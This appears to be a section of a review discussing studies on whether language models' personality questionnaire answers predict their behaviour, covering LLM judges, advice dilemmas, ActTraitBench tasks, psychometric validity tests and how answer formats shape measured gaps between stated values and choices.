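The judges' ratings of responsiveness correlated 0.59 with people's, so they were not simply wrong. But a measure can correlate well with two others that are nearly unrelated to each other. If the judges' ratings were an equal mixture of two unrelated qualities, they would correlate about 0.71 with each. One might be how well a reply fits the user's situation, which people also notice, and the other how closely it resembles the manner that training rewards in an assistant. A self-report that reflected only this manner would agree with the judges but not with people.

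Adding more judges would not solve this problem, because averaging removes their individual errors but not a preference they all share. Contreras kept judges from rating models from their own developers, but models from different developers may have learned to favour similar replies. Agreement between self-reports and judges rose to 0.67 when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so these features don't explain it. When rating verbosity, however, the judges relied heavily on length. Their verbosity ratings correlated 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

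The evidence that judges and self-reports share a preference is at best suggestive. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was just significant (p = .04), but it would not remain so after correcting for tests of all five factors. If a single quality lay behind all three measures, self-reports should have correlated with people's ratings at about 0.32 or more, but with 25 models, the observed 0.18 could fall below that by chance. Whatever the explanation, a developer who wants to know how a model treats people needs some ratings from people.

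### Statements turned into situations

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, kept the human questionnaires but matched the behaviour to them much more closely. They reworded statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness to describe the advice a model gives. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became one about recommending this to others. A model then turned each of 155 such statements into situations in which a user had to choose between an action that fitted the statement and one that went against it.

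In one situation, a sale on a dream trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user has not yet checked their savings or work schedule. Everyone asked preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking immediately. After three people checked every situation, 2,262 remained, and ten more people chose the better action in each. The researchers collected 20 replies per situation from each of 25 models. Another model identified which action each reply recommended, which is simpler than rating responsiveness, and its answers matched the researchers' in all 100 cases they checked.

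Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-reports with their advice only in situations where fewer than 70 per cent of people agreed, so that no answer was obviously the approved one. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of the seven-point scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of these situations. Models' self-reports also often failed to predict how they ranked against each other on a trait. When a single model agreed more strongly with a statement, its advice did not consistently fit the statement better, and for some traits the relation was negative. The researchers show these results as graphs without correlations, so the strength of the relations is uncertain.

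The result for impulsiveness is less contradictory than it sounds. The percentage of impulsive choices depends on which situations the researchers include, so a score of 4 on a questionnaire does not correspond to choosing the impulsive action half the time. A generally cautious person might choose the quicker option in 55 per cent of dilemmas where both options are reasonable. The failure to rank the models is better evidence against the self-reports. However, there was fairly little variation to predict, since ten models from different series agreed with each other at least 83 per cent of the time on average, even where people were evenly divided.

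The situations also measure what a model advises others to do, not how it treats a partner. Advice is a large part of an assistant's behaviour, but a model risks nothing by recommending that a user trust a colleague. Of the four traits, empathy is the closest to agreeableness, and none covers trust. In a summary of the work for Google Research under the same title, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) say that settling the debate over self-reports is beyond the work's scope.

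### Tasks tested on people first

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) seem to have designed the fairest test of the three, *ActTraitBench*, because they included trust and also checked their tasks on people. They wrote 11 short tasks, each for one part of a Big Five trait. In a typical task, the respondent gives a number from 0 to 99 and explains it. In the task for interest in art, for example, the respondent says how many extra points they would pay to decorate a plain but perfectly good cup. GPT-5.4 then scores the number and explanation together from 1 to 5. On 200 responses, its scores matched the median human score exactly 64 per cent of the time and were within one point 98.5 per cent of the time.

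The researchers kept a task only if people's scores on it correlated with their answers to a Big Five questionnaire. They rewrote and retested failed tasks over three rounds, with 47 or 94 people per final task. The correlation was 0.28 for compassion and 0.21 for trust, the weakest of the 11 (p = .04). Some of the final figures are probably too high because tasks were revised until the correlations were significant, and Yang and colleagues call for tests on new participants. A trust task that correlates at most 0.21 with people's stated trust is a poor test of whether a model's stated trust is accurate.

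Fourteen models answered the questionnaire and did the tasks in separate conversations. The researchers used the distribution of people's scores to put both sets of scores on the same scale, then averaged the squared differences between them over the five traits. MiniMax M2.5, for example, reported agreeableness of 4.58 but scored 2.51 in the tasks, a difference of 2.07, or about 4.3 when squared. The average was 0.445 for people, and 11 of the 14 models had a higher average. Eleven models reported more agreeableness than they showed in the tasks, and 13 reported less neuroticism, both in the socially approved direction.

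This measure shows how far apart two scores are, not whether one predicts the other. If every model overstated its agreeableness by one point, the gaps would be large, but the questionnaire would still rank the models perfectly. A gap can also be small even if the questionnaire doesn't predict behaviour. Qwen3 1.7B had the smallest gap (0.189) because its scores on both measures stayed near the midpoint.

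Across the 14 models, the published averages for agreeableness give a correlation of −0.10, with a margin from about −0.60 to 0.45. This result does not support the questionnaire, but a correlation as strong as those usually found in people would also fall well within that margin.

When seven of the models completed the questionnaire and the tasks in the same conversation, the average gap fell from 0.890 to 0.419, slightly below the human figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap fell from 1.834 to 0.350. Yang and colleagues suggest that the earlier answers may have primed the later choices or revealed what the tasks were measuring. Priming similarly raised agreement in the experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues.

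### The case for valid scores

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known defence of personality tests for models. The researchers gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, and 11 other tests of related qualities. To vary the answers, they combined 50 short biographies with different instructions and answer scales, producing 1,250 versions of each test. They concluded that the scores were reliable and valid for some models under specific prompting, with stronger evidence for larger and instruction-tuned models. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), keeps that conclusion.

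They tested validity in three ways:

- **Convergent validity:** agreeableness on one questionnaire should correlate with agreeableness on the other.
- **Discriminant validity:** that correlation should be clearly higher than the correlation with other traits, by at least 0.40 on average.
- **Criterion validity:** each trait should correlate with the 11 other tests about as strongly as it does in people.

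Passing the discriminant test suggests that a model distinguishes between traits. A model that only preferred socially approved answers should fail, because its agreeableness scores would correlate with its conscientiousness scores almost as strongly as with a second measure of agreeableness.

But all three tests compare answers to some questions with answers to others. A model could pass them by giving answers that go together in a certain kind of person, whether or not it behaves like that person. The differences between answers also came from the biographies and wording in the prompts, so the usual caution about persona prompts applies. Serapio-García and colleagues point out that a reliable agreeableness score may not reflect a tendency to behave agreeably in other tasks.

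They came closest to testing behaviour with a writing task. They instructed models to have certain traits, at nine levels of strength, and found that the traits also appeared in the social media posts the models then wrote. Because the instruction shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts, the experiment doesn't show that an uninstructed model's score would predict its writing. In a news release from St John's College, Cambridge, *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García says that the method can be used to test how well an evaluation predicts behaviour in the real world. On that reading, the experiments by Contreras and others are the next step after the published validity tests.

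### What the answer format contributes

A different defence is that self-reports predict behaviour once models no longer have to invent preferences. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested this on 24 models in *Mind the Gap*. They asked each model which of two values, such as truthfulness or privacy, mattered more to it, and used the answers to rank 16 values. They made a second ranking from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas where these values conflicted, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation measures how closely each model's stated priorities match its choices, but it doesn't test whether models that report more of a trait also show more of it.

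When models had to pick a side in both the direct questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two varied widely from model to model. The researchers then allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as answers to the direct questions only. The correlation rose in most models, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 in Llama 3.1 405B. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many models.

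Both changes occur largely because the rankings count only decisive answers. Suppose a model firmly prefers truthfulness to creativity but has no preference between creativity and adaptability. If it has to choose between the last two, the wording or the order of the options may decide the answer, and the ranking will count that answer as a real preference. Allowing a neutral answer removes such guesses, so the ranking depends more on the firm preferences, which are also the most likely to show in the dilemmas.

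Neutral answers can remove almost all the data from the dilemmas. Sixteen values make 120 possible pairs. If a model answers "Depends" in 95 per cent of 3,000 dilemmas, only 150 decisions remain, little more than one per pair, and a ranking based on so few is mostly noise. The model's priorities could be the same in all three versions of the experiment. The answer format therefore creates part of the measured gap between words and choices.

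This does not make 0.7 more correct than the other figures, because leaving out weak preferences also leaves out the cases where a self-report is most likely to fail. A user may still need the model to decide in those cases. "Depends" may also be the most accurate answer for a model whose choices vary with the situation, rather than a way to avoid the question. In the version with the highest correlations, more capable models tended to show closer agreement (a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models), so the most capable models may have clearer priorities to report.

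Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt before the dilemmas. This brought the choices of a few small models closer to their rankings, but many others, including the Claude models, agreed with their own rankings less than before. That would not be expected if models simply acted on whatever their prompt contained. The researchers cite earlier work in which the same method helped much more with three values than with six, so sixteen ranked values may be too many to apply at once.

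The answer format matters for the other experiments too. Taubenfeld and colleagues had to forbid models from recommending both actions, because most otherwise said either was possible. Contreras used statements and multiple-choice items that were meant to measure the same habits, but the two formats produced unrelated rankings of the models (an average correlation of −0.07). A trust score may also depend on whether a model rates a statement or chooses between replies.

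However, question format is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Mahajan and colleagues found that self-reports predicted choices best when the questions allowed neutral answers but the choices did not. Taubenfeld and colleagues used a similar format, and self-reports still predicted choices poorly. Contreras let models give neutral ratings and then write free-form replies to the user, so forced choices can't explain the average correlation of 0.09 in that study.
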